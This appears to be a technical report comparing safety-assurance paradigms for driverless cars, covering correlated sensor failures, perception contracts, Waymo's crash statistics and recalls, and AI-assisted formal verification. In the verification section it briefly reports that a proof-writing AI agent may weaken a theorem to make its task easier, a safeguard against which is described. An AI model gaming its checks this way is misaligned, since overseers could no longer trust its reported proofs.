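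Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a majority vote among three sensing subsystems, and they allow for some dependence between the subsystems' failures. If each subsystem has a probability p of missing a danger and the same probability of reporting a false one, the combined probability of error is at most 6cp². Here c is the largest factor by which the probability of any two subsystems failing together exceeds what it would be if they failed independently. If c is near 1, engineers could support an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing each subsystem for around 10⁵ hours instead of testing the whole system for 10⁹.

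In the low-sun example, c is about 23,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small for different kinds of sensor, since bad weather affects cameras and stray metal objects affect radar. This is plausible for a camera and a radar, but they don't measure c. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10⁷ hours. It allows one failure per 10⁴ hours for a camera subsystem and the same for a subsystem with radar and lidar. If the failures were independent, both subsystems would fail in the same hour once in 10⁸ hours, so c can be at most 10 if the system is to meet the target.

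The available measurements suggest caution about assuming that networks fail independently. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks on simple image tasks such as recognising handwritten characters. Even when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting weights, their errors had a correlation of about 0.6. If two such networks each got 1 per cent of images wrong, both would be wrong on about 0.6 per cent of images, 60 times the 0.01 per cent that independence predicts. The correlation in the low-sun example is lower, at 0.48.

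Gottschalk and colleagues could train the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the networks were still far from independent. These tasks are very different from street scenes, so the figure of 0.6 doesn't carry over to cars, but it does show that separate development isn't enough to justify multiplying the rates.

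A sounder calculation uses the monitor's failure rate in cases where the network has already failed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) does something similar for driving decisions. In some of its experiments, it assumes that the failure rate of these decisions rises from 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ once perception has failed. Measuring the real rates takes a lot of testing. Showing that the two networks together meet the target would take 15 million hours of driving, the same as for one network, unless the engineers already knew which conditions to stage.

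### Perception contracts

Another approach is to state how wrong the network may be and design the controller to tolerate those errors. A perception contract gives, for each true state of the road, the set of outputs the network may produce. The network's real outputs must stay within the set, and the car must remain safe whichever output in the set the controller receives. Engineers can prove the safety requirement by analysing the controller and the car's motion, but they have to check the network's outputs against data.

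*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses such contracts in reverse while the car is driving. The method estimates which true states could have produced the network's output, and the controller acts on the riskiest. If the braking network estimated that a person was 30 metres away and the true distance could be anywhere from 24 to 33 metres, the controller would use 24. That is less than the RSS distance of 26 metres, so the car would brake.

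The team tested this in simulation on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect perception, but only nine with the real networks, all in clear weather. In the other 45 it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73 per cent) safe, and the corrected runs took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception.

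Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the contract holds, and they trace the 12 remaining failures to states outside the estimated set. They learned the contract from about 5,000 examples, and it held for 91.2 per cent of the test data. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering controller but only six with another.

These results are encouraging for errors in estimated distance. A missed pedestrian is much harder to correct, because the network then outputs "no person". If the network can miss people in glare, a correct contract has to include a person directly ahead among the states that could produce this output. A controller that acted on the riskiest of these states would brake on every empty street unless the car could detect glare.

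### Cheaper proofs, same assumption

By late 2026, AI had greatly reduced the expert time needed to prove properties of conventional code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

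In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a general coding agent the 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time. An expert can take hours or days to prove one such lemma. The agent proved all 4,257 without expert help, as well as 217 lemmas about standard libraries of the Rust programming language. Earlier automatic systems had proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems in their benchmarks, most of which were easier.

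Nobody has to trust the agent, because a small, separate program checks every proof. But people had already written the statements that Kan and colleagues' agent proved. *SeVerus* (2026), which tests agents on verified Rust projects, found that all three models succeeded less often and cost more as they were given less of the surrounding proof material. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) warns that an agent may also make its task easier by weakening the theorem. Kan and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any attempt that changes or drops a target lemma.

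It would be useful to prove that the braking code commands a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² whenever the reported distance is below the safe distance. The code is short, so this was never the laborious part of the safety argument. Making proofs easier to produce helps more with operating systems, communication software and complicated fallback logic like that of Fu and colleagues. None of these proofs can establish that the reported distance is correct, because they all treat it as an input.

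Tolmach and Klaus make the general point in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that engineers should aim for statistical guarantees about learned components and work out what these imply for the whole system. For the braking car, the proof would show that the car stops if the reported distance is accurate enough, and testing would have to measure how often it is that accurate.

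### The price of caution

A cautious enclosure brakes when it doesn't need to. A monitor that checks 30 images a second makes about a billion checks in 10,000 hours, so to brake needlessly no more than once in that time, it can raise only about one false alarm per billion checks. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but that result is compatible with a false alarm in as many as 3.6 per cent of such scenarios.

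Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the car act only after five suspicious images in a row, but it travels another 2.3 metres in that time. If they add a second detector and let either one trigger the brakes, the car overlooks fewer people but brakes for the false alarms of both. The majority vote of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limits both kinds of error but requires a third subsystem.

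Hidden pedestrians make the trade-off worse. Beside the parked van, where the car has 8 metres to stop, the RSS formula with the values above limits it to 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid such slow driving by assuming that hidden pedestrians won't step out suddenly. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover one of the accidents that the braking system exists to prevent.

The arrangement also needs a fallback that is simpler than driving and reliably safe. Stopping is usually enough for a car on a city street at 50 km/h, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, and a car that stops in a live motorway lane creates a new hazard. Fu and colleagues cite a warning that finding a safe place to stop on a motorway could take several minutes. During that time the fallback has to steer, change lanes and perceive other traffic, so it needs much of the perception that engineers wanted to avoid relying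 on.

Yang and Wang list milder responses, such as slowing down, keeping a larger distance or switching to a simpler controller. A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h when its monitor detects a possible problem cuts its braking distance from about 16 metres to 6. Slowing down is often a better response to weak evidence than an emergency stop, but it doesn't guarantee safety if a person is already too close.

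### When one network does all the driving

Some developers train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Such an end-to-end network need not output the intermediate results that the other methods rely on, such as a distance or a detected pedestrian. Miao and colleagues' method requires separate perception and control stages, and the monitor Yang and Wang tested reads labels and confidence scores.

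Engineers could train the network to report pedestrians as an additional output, which a monitor could then check. However, the network's commands might not depend on those reports. The monitor could catch the network accelerating after it reported a pedestrian 20 metres away, but not if the network failed to report the pedestrian, because the two outputs would then agree.

RSS still applies, because it constrains what the car does and not how the software decides. If a radar measures a solid object 24 metres ahead and the network commands more speed, a checker can override the network without access to its weights. The proof of the checker would not change. But the checker now has to get all its information about the road from its own sensors, and the guarantee covers only dangers those sensors can detect.

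A distance and a speed may be enough for emergency braking. A checker for the whole driving task would also need information about who has priority, where the lanes run and whether a road worker has just turned a stop sign round. Radar can't supply that information. A camera could, but interpreting its images would take another learned component, and engineers would again have to show that it doesn't miss the same things as the first.

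## Checking the claims against a robotaxi fleet in service

The braking car is hypothetical, but Alphabet's Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Its crash record is very good, and long enough to compare with that of human drivers. But its cars have mishandled several situations, including stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes, and incidents of both kinds continued after the fixes.

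### Three serious crashes instead of 58

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes on all roads except freeways with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

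The headline figure is 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or 55 fewer. The unrounded reduction is 94.82 per cent, so human drivers would have had 55/0.9482, or 58, and Waymo had 3. The city figures agree. A rate of 0.01 per million miles over 92 million miles in Phoenix is one crash, 0.02 over 82 million miles in San Francisco is about two, and the other three cities had none. The same arithmetic gives the counts for airbags and for injuries of any kind:

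| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's counts. If the fleet's true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, it would have three or fewer 2.5 per cent of the time. Since 8.8 is 15 per cent of the human figure of 58, the reduction is probably at least 85 per cent. This calculation treats the human figure as exact. Chance should have little effect on that figure, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, but the ranges don't allow for other errors in the benchmark.

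The smallest clear improvement is in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with an injury, against 169 expected, and they make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. The published totals don't show which vehicle was in front, let alone how often the Waymo had braked without cause, which the braking car's engineers would want to know.

At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 18 million hours. The 3/p rule requires 30 million hours without a collision to support the braking car's target, so even this fleet hasn't driven long enough for that test.

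### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and must then account for three differences between the two data sets.

The first is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. Police records for the whole United States in 2022 contain 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo uses crashed vehicles because its own figure is the number of Waymo cars in crashes divided by the miles those cars drove. Using crashes instead would be a mistake and would nearly halve the benchmark, but three serious crashes would still be about 91 per cent fewer than the 32 expected under that lower benchmark.

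Crash rates also vary by location. Suppose human drivers have 0.5 serious crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 0.1 in its suburbs, and do 20 per cent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 0.18. If Waymo does 80 per cent of its driving in the centre, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 0.42. Waymo makes this adjustment by weighting the human crash rate in each small area of a city by the miles its own cars drive there.

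People also don't report many crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any kind to allow for this. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The figures for serious injuries and airbags aren't corrected, so if some of those human crashes also go unreported, Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

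### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo makes no statistical claim about deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. Both thresholds are rough because they use a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads.

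Waymo's count of crashes causing serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most three of those crashes were fatal. Deaths may not have fallen by a similar percentage, because a driverless car could avoid most of the crashes that human drivers have and still have a few very severe ones of a new kind, which would take far longer to show up.

Waymo also cites a simulation in which its software replaced human drivers in real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is reasonable evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it can't cover crashes that only a driverless car would have.

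### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a critic might ask for a comparison with sober, attentive ones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars, a more demanding benchmark. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but both comparison groups still include drunk drivers.

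A robotaxi travelling between passengers has nobody inside to injure, which would make any driving software look safer. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone involved in a crash, and that airbags inflate whether or not the car is empty. The reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injuries, so this answer is fairly convincing.

The comparison has other gaps. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. None of these cities gets much snow. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it. The total is only three, so a few missing reports could matter, but if five more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 86 per cent.

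Waymo supplies the data and benefits from them, but it publishes the crash identifiers and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Its methods have also passed peer review.

The most important objection for a safety argument is that Waymo combines the miles driven by every version of its software. It does this because dividing them would leave too few miles for each version, and it relies on separate checks before each release. The combined total is good evidence that the fleet has prevented many injuries, but much weaker evidence about software that Waymo installed last month. Waymo doesn't claim otherwise, and uses its safety case to judge whether a release is safe enough.

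### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car hadn't stopped for one. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus close to children getting off, and turned left around it. Because Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before.

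More incidents came to light. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 that school year, according to The Robot Report. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had a feature that kept the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. The feature had caused no trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

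The first case Waymo knew of was on 22 September. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, so the recall required no further work. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. The district's count is higher, but it includes every pass the district documented, whatever the cause and whether or not the police issued a citation.

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its lights flashing and both stop arms out, but the agent answered "No" and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before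 the Waymo did.

NHTSA opened a second inquiry on 6 November 2026, this time into whether the update had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

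Most incidents came after the update, so it didn't eliminate the behaviour, but it may have made it less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the update and the new inquiry. If there had been 10 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next ten, two thirds would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 60 per cent. NHTSA hasn't made the total public, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers.

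### Closed lanes and hand signals

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a similar course of events on freeways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. They had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard.

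Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in a work zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car that could drive without a person had the update.

In the autumn, cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites Waymo's filings for eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That is 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days ending on 18 May. The fleet's freeway mileage may have changed between the two periods, so the rate per mile could have risen or fallen. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

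California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three cars had entered roadworks on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets.

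On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed lanes had no final remedy, so for now the cars stay off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

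The cars made the same mistake in groups, including seven cars on one day in May. Unlike human drivers, who differ from one another, cars with the same software share its weaknesses, so a single unfamiliar closure can cause several of them to make the same mistake.

### How both findings can be true

The crash statistics and the recalls cover different things. Neither the school-bus incidents that Waymo linked to the August release nor the closed-lane incidents of the autumn ended in a collision, so the crash totals don't include them. The freeway incidents would be excluded anyway, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

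Even a school-bus fault that did injure children might not show up in the totals. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles and received 12 citations for passing school buses. If one such pass in 1,000 seriously injured a child, the fault would have caused about 0.2 serious crashes had it been present for all 271 million miles. If the cars had passed ten times as many buses as the citations suggest, it would have caused about two serious crashes, and the total reduction would still have been 91 per cent.

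That would not reassure a parent in Austin, and Koopman and Widen's separate constraints are meant for such cases. A city could reasonably welcome a fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do and still require it to stop for every school bus.

Waymo's cars may also pass fewer stopped buses than people do. On that January morning, five human drivers made the same mistake. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses, but the filing doesn't include the figures. A useful comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for its count.

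### What each paradigm would have said beforehand

Under the probabilistic paradigm, a forecast based on the fleet's earlier miles would have correctly predicted few serious injuries on surface streets. But it would have contained no warning about school buses, because the event that analysts were counting didn't occur. They could have counted passes of stopped school buses instead. By the 3/p rule, they would need about 30,000 encounters without a pass to show that a car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000.

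Functional safety offered the best chance of catching the August fault. The law requires a stopped car to stay where it is until the bus withdraws its stop arm, and that requirement is clear enough to test. A team that traced it through the software and repeated the tests for every release might have noticed that the new predictions could trigger the older feature, but only if the simulated bus waited long enough for the car to start moving again. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo ran such a test. The process would have helped less with cones that the car didn't recognise, because no equally precise requirement exists for them.

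If the filing's account is right, formal verification could also have caught the August fault. Engineers could have used a verifier to check that the planning software never starts moving from a standstill while it has an active school bus on record, whatever it predicts the bus will do, and the verifier would have found a counterexample. The same property could still hold in January, however, because the agent's answer removed the active bus from the information the planner was using. RSS would not have forbidden the manoeuvre as long as the car kept its distance from every visible child and no hidden child ran out faster than the rule assumes.

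SOTIF engineers would have listed school buses, roadworks and traffic police before the first drive, so these weren't unknown situations in the way that a yellow raincoat was. But nobody had found the particular circumstances that made the software fail, such as an officer stepping out of view or another hazard beside a row of cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar failure in another recall. Engineers would certainly have listed floods, but on faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross would slow down without stopping.

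Another incident most closely resembles the example of the braking car. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. An analysis under any of the paradigms would have identified this danger, since it is the same as in the parked van case. As in that case, the open question is how slowly the car should have been travelling.

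### Fixing one condition at a time

Waymo's repairs dealt with the causes its engineers had found, but the same dangerous behaviour recurred for other reasons. The November 2025 update stopped the car from prioritising getting out of the bus's way, but it could not correct a remote agent who misread the scene. The measures after April concerned planned closures and their signs, but in May the cars drove between cones.

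The heavy-tail argument leads engineers to expect this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the tail is heavy. Two causes for the bus incidents and a handful for the closed-lane incidents could be most of a short list or the start of a very long one. Sorting the bus incidents by cause shows that new types are still appearing, although the single label "passed a school bus" makes them look like one unsolved problem.

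The August release raised a problem that fixing known faults can't solve. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles the month before, and the feature that later caused the trouble was already in use, but a change elsewhere in the software made it dangerous. The tests that engineers repeat after each update therefore have to include conditions that have never caused trouble.

Waymo also fixed the August fault quickly. It identified the cause in October, about a month after the first known case, and updated the whole fleet by mid-November. No carmaker could retrain thousands of human drivers in that time. Fixing one condition at a time may still be worthwhile for conditions that occur often, even if it never covers every condition.

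### Remote assistance

Koopman argues that people have to handle what the software can't, through remote assistance. A person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. Waymo has used remote assistance from the beginning. The company says the service is part of the reason it could expand safely, and that an independent audit found the service in line with industry best practices.

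Agents can help only if the car detects that it needs help. Suppose it requests help in 90 out of 100 difficult situations and the agents give the right answer 99 per cent of the time. About 11 situations then go wrong, and better agents could prevent only one of them, because in the other ten the car never requested help. A car that misclassifies a closed lane as open won't request help, and failure to detect the roadworks may have been the sole cause of some of the May incidents. Waymo's June remedy is useful, but it gave agents more ability to help only after a car had entered roadworks.

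Time also limits what a remote agent can do. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it has to slow down or stop safely before anybody can advise it. No agent could have answered in time in the cases of the child in Santa Monica or the woman in the glare. The braking car stops from full speed in 2.3 seconds, and someone who hasn't been watching could hardly understand the scene in that time, let alone reply.

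Remote assistance suits cases in which the car has already stopped and can wait, as it had in the January incident. The software did what Koopman would want. It stopped the car, detected its uncertainty and sent a clear question to a remote agent, who answered incorrectly. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why. One wrong answer doesn't show how often agents make mistakes, and an audit of the service doesn't either unless it measures the error rate in difficult cases.

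Engineers could make such mistakes less dangerous by limiting what an agent's answer can do. A "yes" could keep the car stopped, while a "no" could let it move only if its own sensors detected neither flashing lights nor an extended arm. The car would then pass an active bus only if both the agent and the sensors were wrong. But it would wait needlessly when either raised a false alarm, and it might block the road, perhaps in front of the bus itself, which the feature for priority vehicles was meant to prevent.

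## Comparing the four paradigms on the same failures

This comparison uses the hypothetical braking car because Waymo's fleet has met only some of the ways a driverless car can fail. Of the seven failures below, at least one paradigm can find each of the first four before release. None reliably finds the other three, which are an unforeseen object, a later change in the streets and a deliberate attack.

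### Two faults in the car

A cosmic ray can flip a single bit of a weight in the car's memory. If it flips the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format, the weight changes by about one part in eight million. If it flips the highest bit of the exponent, 0.5 becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸ and the network's output is probably useless. Functional safety engineers know that memory fails in this way, so before release they fit memory that corrects single-bit errors and program the car to check its weights regularly against a checksum. SOTIF engineers leave such faults to functional safety. A verifier reads the weights from a file, so its proof covers the trained network and not a damaged copy. A road test would count a resulting collision but wouldn't identify the cause.

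Suppose an error in the code that shrinks each camera image also squashes the image vertically by 10 per cent. People look shorter, so the network places them too far away. The car starts to brake when the network reports that a person is 16.3 metres ahead, but she is only 14.7 metres away, and the car hits her at 16 km/h. Functional-safety engineers would find this error by comparing the code's output with a reference image, since scaling has an exact requirement. Engineers trying to prove the scaling code correct would also find it, but a proof about the network alone would not reveal it, because the network receives the image after scaling. Anyone who tested the car with a dummy on a track would see the problem on the first day, because it affects every stop.

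### Three gaps in perception

SOTIF engineers would identify low sun as a hazard, since glare is a well-known problem for cameras. Functional safety misses it because nothing malfunctions. A proof covers it only if the perception surrogate can generate glare, and the world model of Akinwande and colleagues varies the sun's altitude but not its direction. At the rates in the event tree, low sun causes one collision per million hours of driving. A test fleet of 50 cars driving a combined 30,000 hours a month would take almost three years to reach a million hours, so the first collision would probably come after release.

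The training data may also leave out some groups of people, such as wheelchair users. SOTIF engineers can find this gap by comparing the data with the people who use the streets, and the data checks in TR 5469 serve the same purpose within functional safety. A proof would not reveal the gap if the surrogate learned from the same images.

Counting collisions might not reveal this gap even after release. Suppose one encounter in 500 is with a wheelchair user, and the network misses one in 5,000 wheelchair users, who can't jump clear. Suppose it misses one in a million other people, and half of those it misses jump clear. With one encounter every ten hours, the total is about 9 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. That meets the target of 10⁻⁷, although a wheelchair user in the car's path is 400 times as likely to be hit as anyone else.

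A man carrying a large mirror across the road is an example of an object nobody has thought of. The camera sees a reflection of an empty street. Functional safety and formal verification would both miss him, and SOTIF engineers might come across mirrors by luck. If the car meets this situation once in 10⁹ hours, a 30-million-hour road test has only a 3 per cent chance of including it. But the probabilistic paradigm doesn't need a list of such objects. The probabilistic claim can still hold if the test misses one, because one such object uses up only 1 per cent of the allowed rate. If there were a thousand equally rare objects, they would together exceed the target tenfold, but the test would probably include about 30 collisions with them.

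### A change in the streets and a deliberate attack

No test before release can include electric scooters that become popular a year later. If they raise the collision rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, a fleet that drives three million hours a year would have its first collision after about four months on average. SOTIF engineers who monitor unusual events could notice sooner. If the fleet records one such event every 50 hours and 1 per cent of them involve scooters, the engineers would receive about 50 scooter reports each month.

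A proof that assumes pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s doesn't cover a scooter at 7 m/s. But the assumption is explicit, so the car can measure people's speeds and report when somebody exceeds 2 m/s. Functional-safety engineers repeat their analysis when they change the car, so the arrival of scooters on the street wouldn't prompt them to repeat it.

Finally, somebody could print a pattern on a coat that stops the network from recognising the wearer as a person. Road testing is poor evidence against this, because how often such coats appear depends on what people decide to do. Formal verification suits the problem better in principle, since a proof covers every input in a set, including the worst. However, local robustness proofs allow only tiny changes to each pixel, and a coat changes many pixels by large amounts. Given how many such attacks exist, Bensalem and colleagues think a neural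 network by itself is unlikely ever to be free of faults. Functional safety and SOTIF both leave deliberate attacks to cybersecurity.

### What each claim requires

| Paradigm | What engineers must list | Evidence | Form of the claim | What the claim depends on | When an unlisted condition occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | Faults and the hazards they cause | Analyses, reviews, tests and hardware failure rates | Malfunctions leave no unreasonable risk | Complete requirements | No measure addresses it |
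| Probabilistic, testing the whole car | The kinds of harm to count | Hours driven and harmful events | The rate is below a limit, with stated confidence | An unchanged car and a stable mix of conditions | Any harm counts if it happens during the test |
| SOTIF | Known triggering conditions | Analysis, simulation, driving and the rate of new types | The residual risk meets the acceptance criterion | How well the search reaches rare conditions | Engineers can add it once somebody notices it |
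| Formal verification | The input set, the property and the assumptions | A proof | The property holds for every input in the set | A model that matches the car and the street | The proof covers it only if it is in the set |

When nobody can list every way the car may fail, only testing the whole car still supports a claim about its total risk. A proof can support a narrower claim about a stated set of inputs. SOTIF can make the car safer, and functional safety can justify trust in the car's conventional parts.

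### Does functional safety really need a list?

*Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the traditional procedure as identifying failure mechanisms and building a test and a safety argument for each. It contrasts this with software validation, where unknown problems are a central concern.

An ordinary test could catch the scaling error without anyone predicting it, because the test relied on an exact requirement instead of a list of possible mistakes. Functional safety therefore needs either a list of faults or a complete specification, and the network has neither.

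### Is the input set a list in disguise?

A proof can cover every input in its set without checking them one by one, as the stopping-distance proof showed. By contrast, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that checks a network at every point on a grid of inputs against tables of correct answers. This finds every error at the grid points, but it requires about 100 million checks for five inputs with 40 levels each, and it would be impossible for camera images.

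A critic could object that for a camera, the surrogate's training images are just another list, and would be largely right. The objection is much weaker for planners and checkers, which don't work with images.

Experts at a 2024 seminar reached a similar conclusion. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports their findings that proofs depend on their context and that researchers had already verified planning components. The experts also thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. The braking proofs of 2026 showed that this prediction was wrong for images of 32 by 32 pixels, but not for the cameras a real car needs.

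### Can SOTIF engineers measure what they haven't found?

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for deciding whether few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. The standard does suggest 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

Covering every scenario on a list isn't enough, because coverage doesn't give the probability of a crash. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 600 such faults would prevent 0.12 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.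 A search that finds many strange scenarios may therefore improve safety less than ordinary driving that finds one common problem.

The best objection to this pessimism is that engineers can estimate how much they haven't seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation to conditions that appear in the data fewer than a chosen number of times. If that number is above three, three images of wheelchair users would not count as adequate coverage.

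*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios engineers must record to be confident of having seen every category above a chosen frequency. Suppose there are 1,000 categories, each making up one scenario in 10,000. Engineers would need about 99,000 scenarios to be 95 per cent confident of having seen all of them, compared with about 30,000 for any particular one. If each category were ten times rarer, they would need ten times as many scenarios.

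So SOTIF engineers can sometimes show that the search has gone far enough, at least for conditions above a certain frequency, but not that it is complete. The estimates come from the probabilistic paradigm, so they too require a stable mix of conditions.

### Does a failure rate need a list of conditions?

Statistical methods can assess a network of any size without examining its weights, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that their reliability depends on how engineers choose the samples. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to using a single failure rate for all miles. He gives each operating condition an uncertain failure rate and an uncertain share of the driving, then multiplies each rate by its share and adds the results to get the total. In his constructed examples, the predicted risk could rise even after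 accident-free driving.

The braking car shows how this can happen. An assessor assumes that 2 per cent of encounters occur in low sun. With the event tree's miss rates, this gives a predicted rate of about 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. After 10,000 hours without a collision, the log contains 1,000 encounters, 60 of them in low sun. Sixty successes are too few to change an estimated miss rate of one in 1,000 by much, but the share of encounters in low sun now appears to be 6 per cent. The predicted rate therefore nearly triples, to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour.

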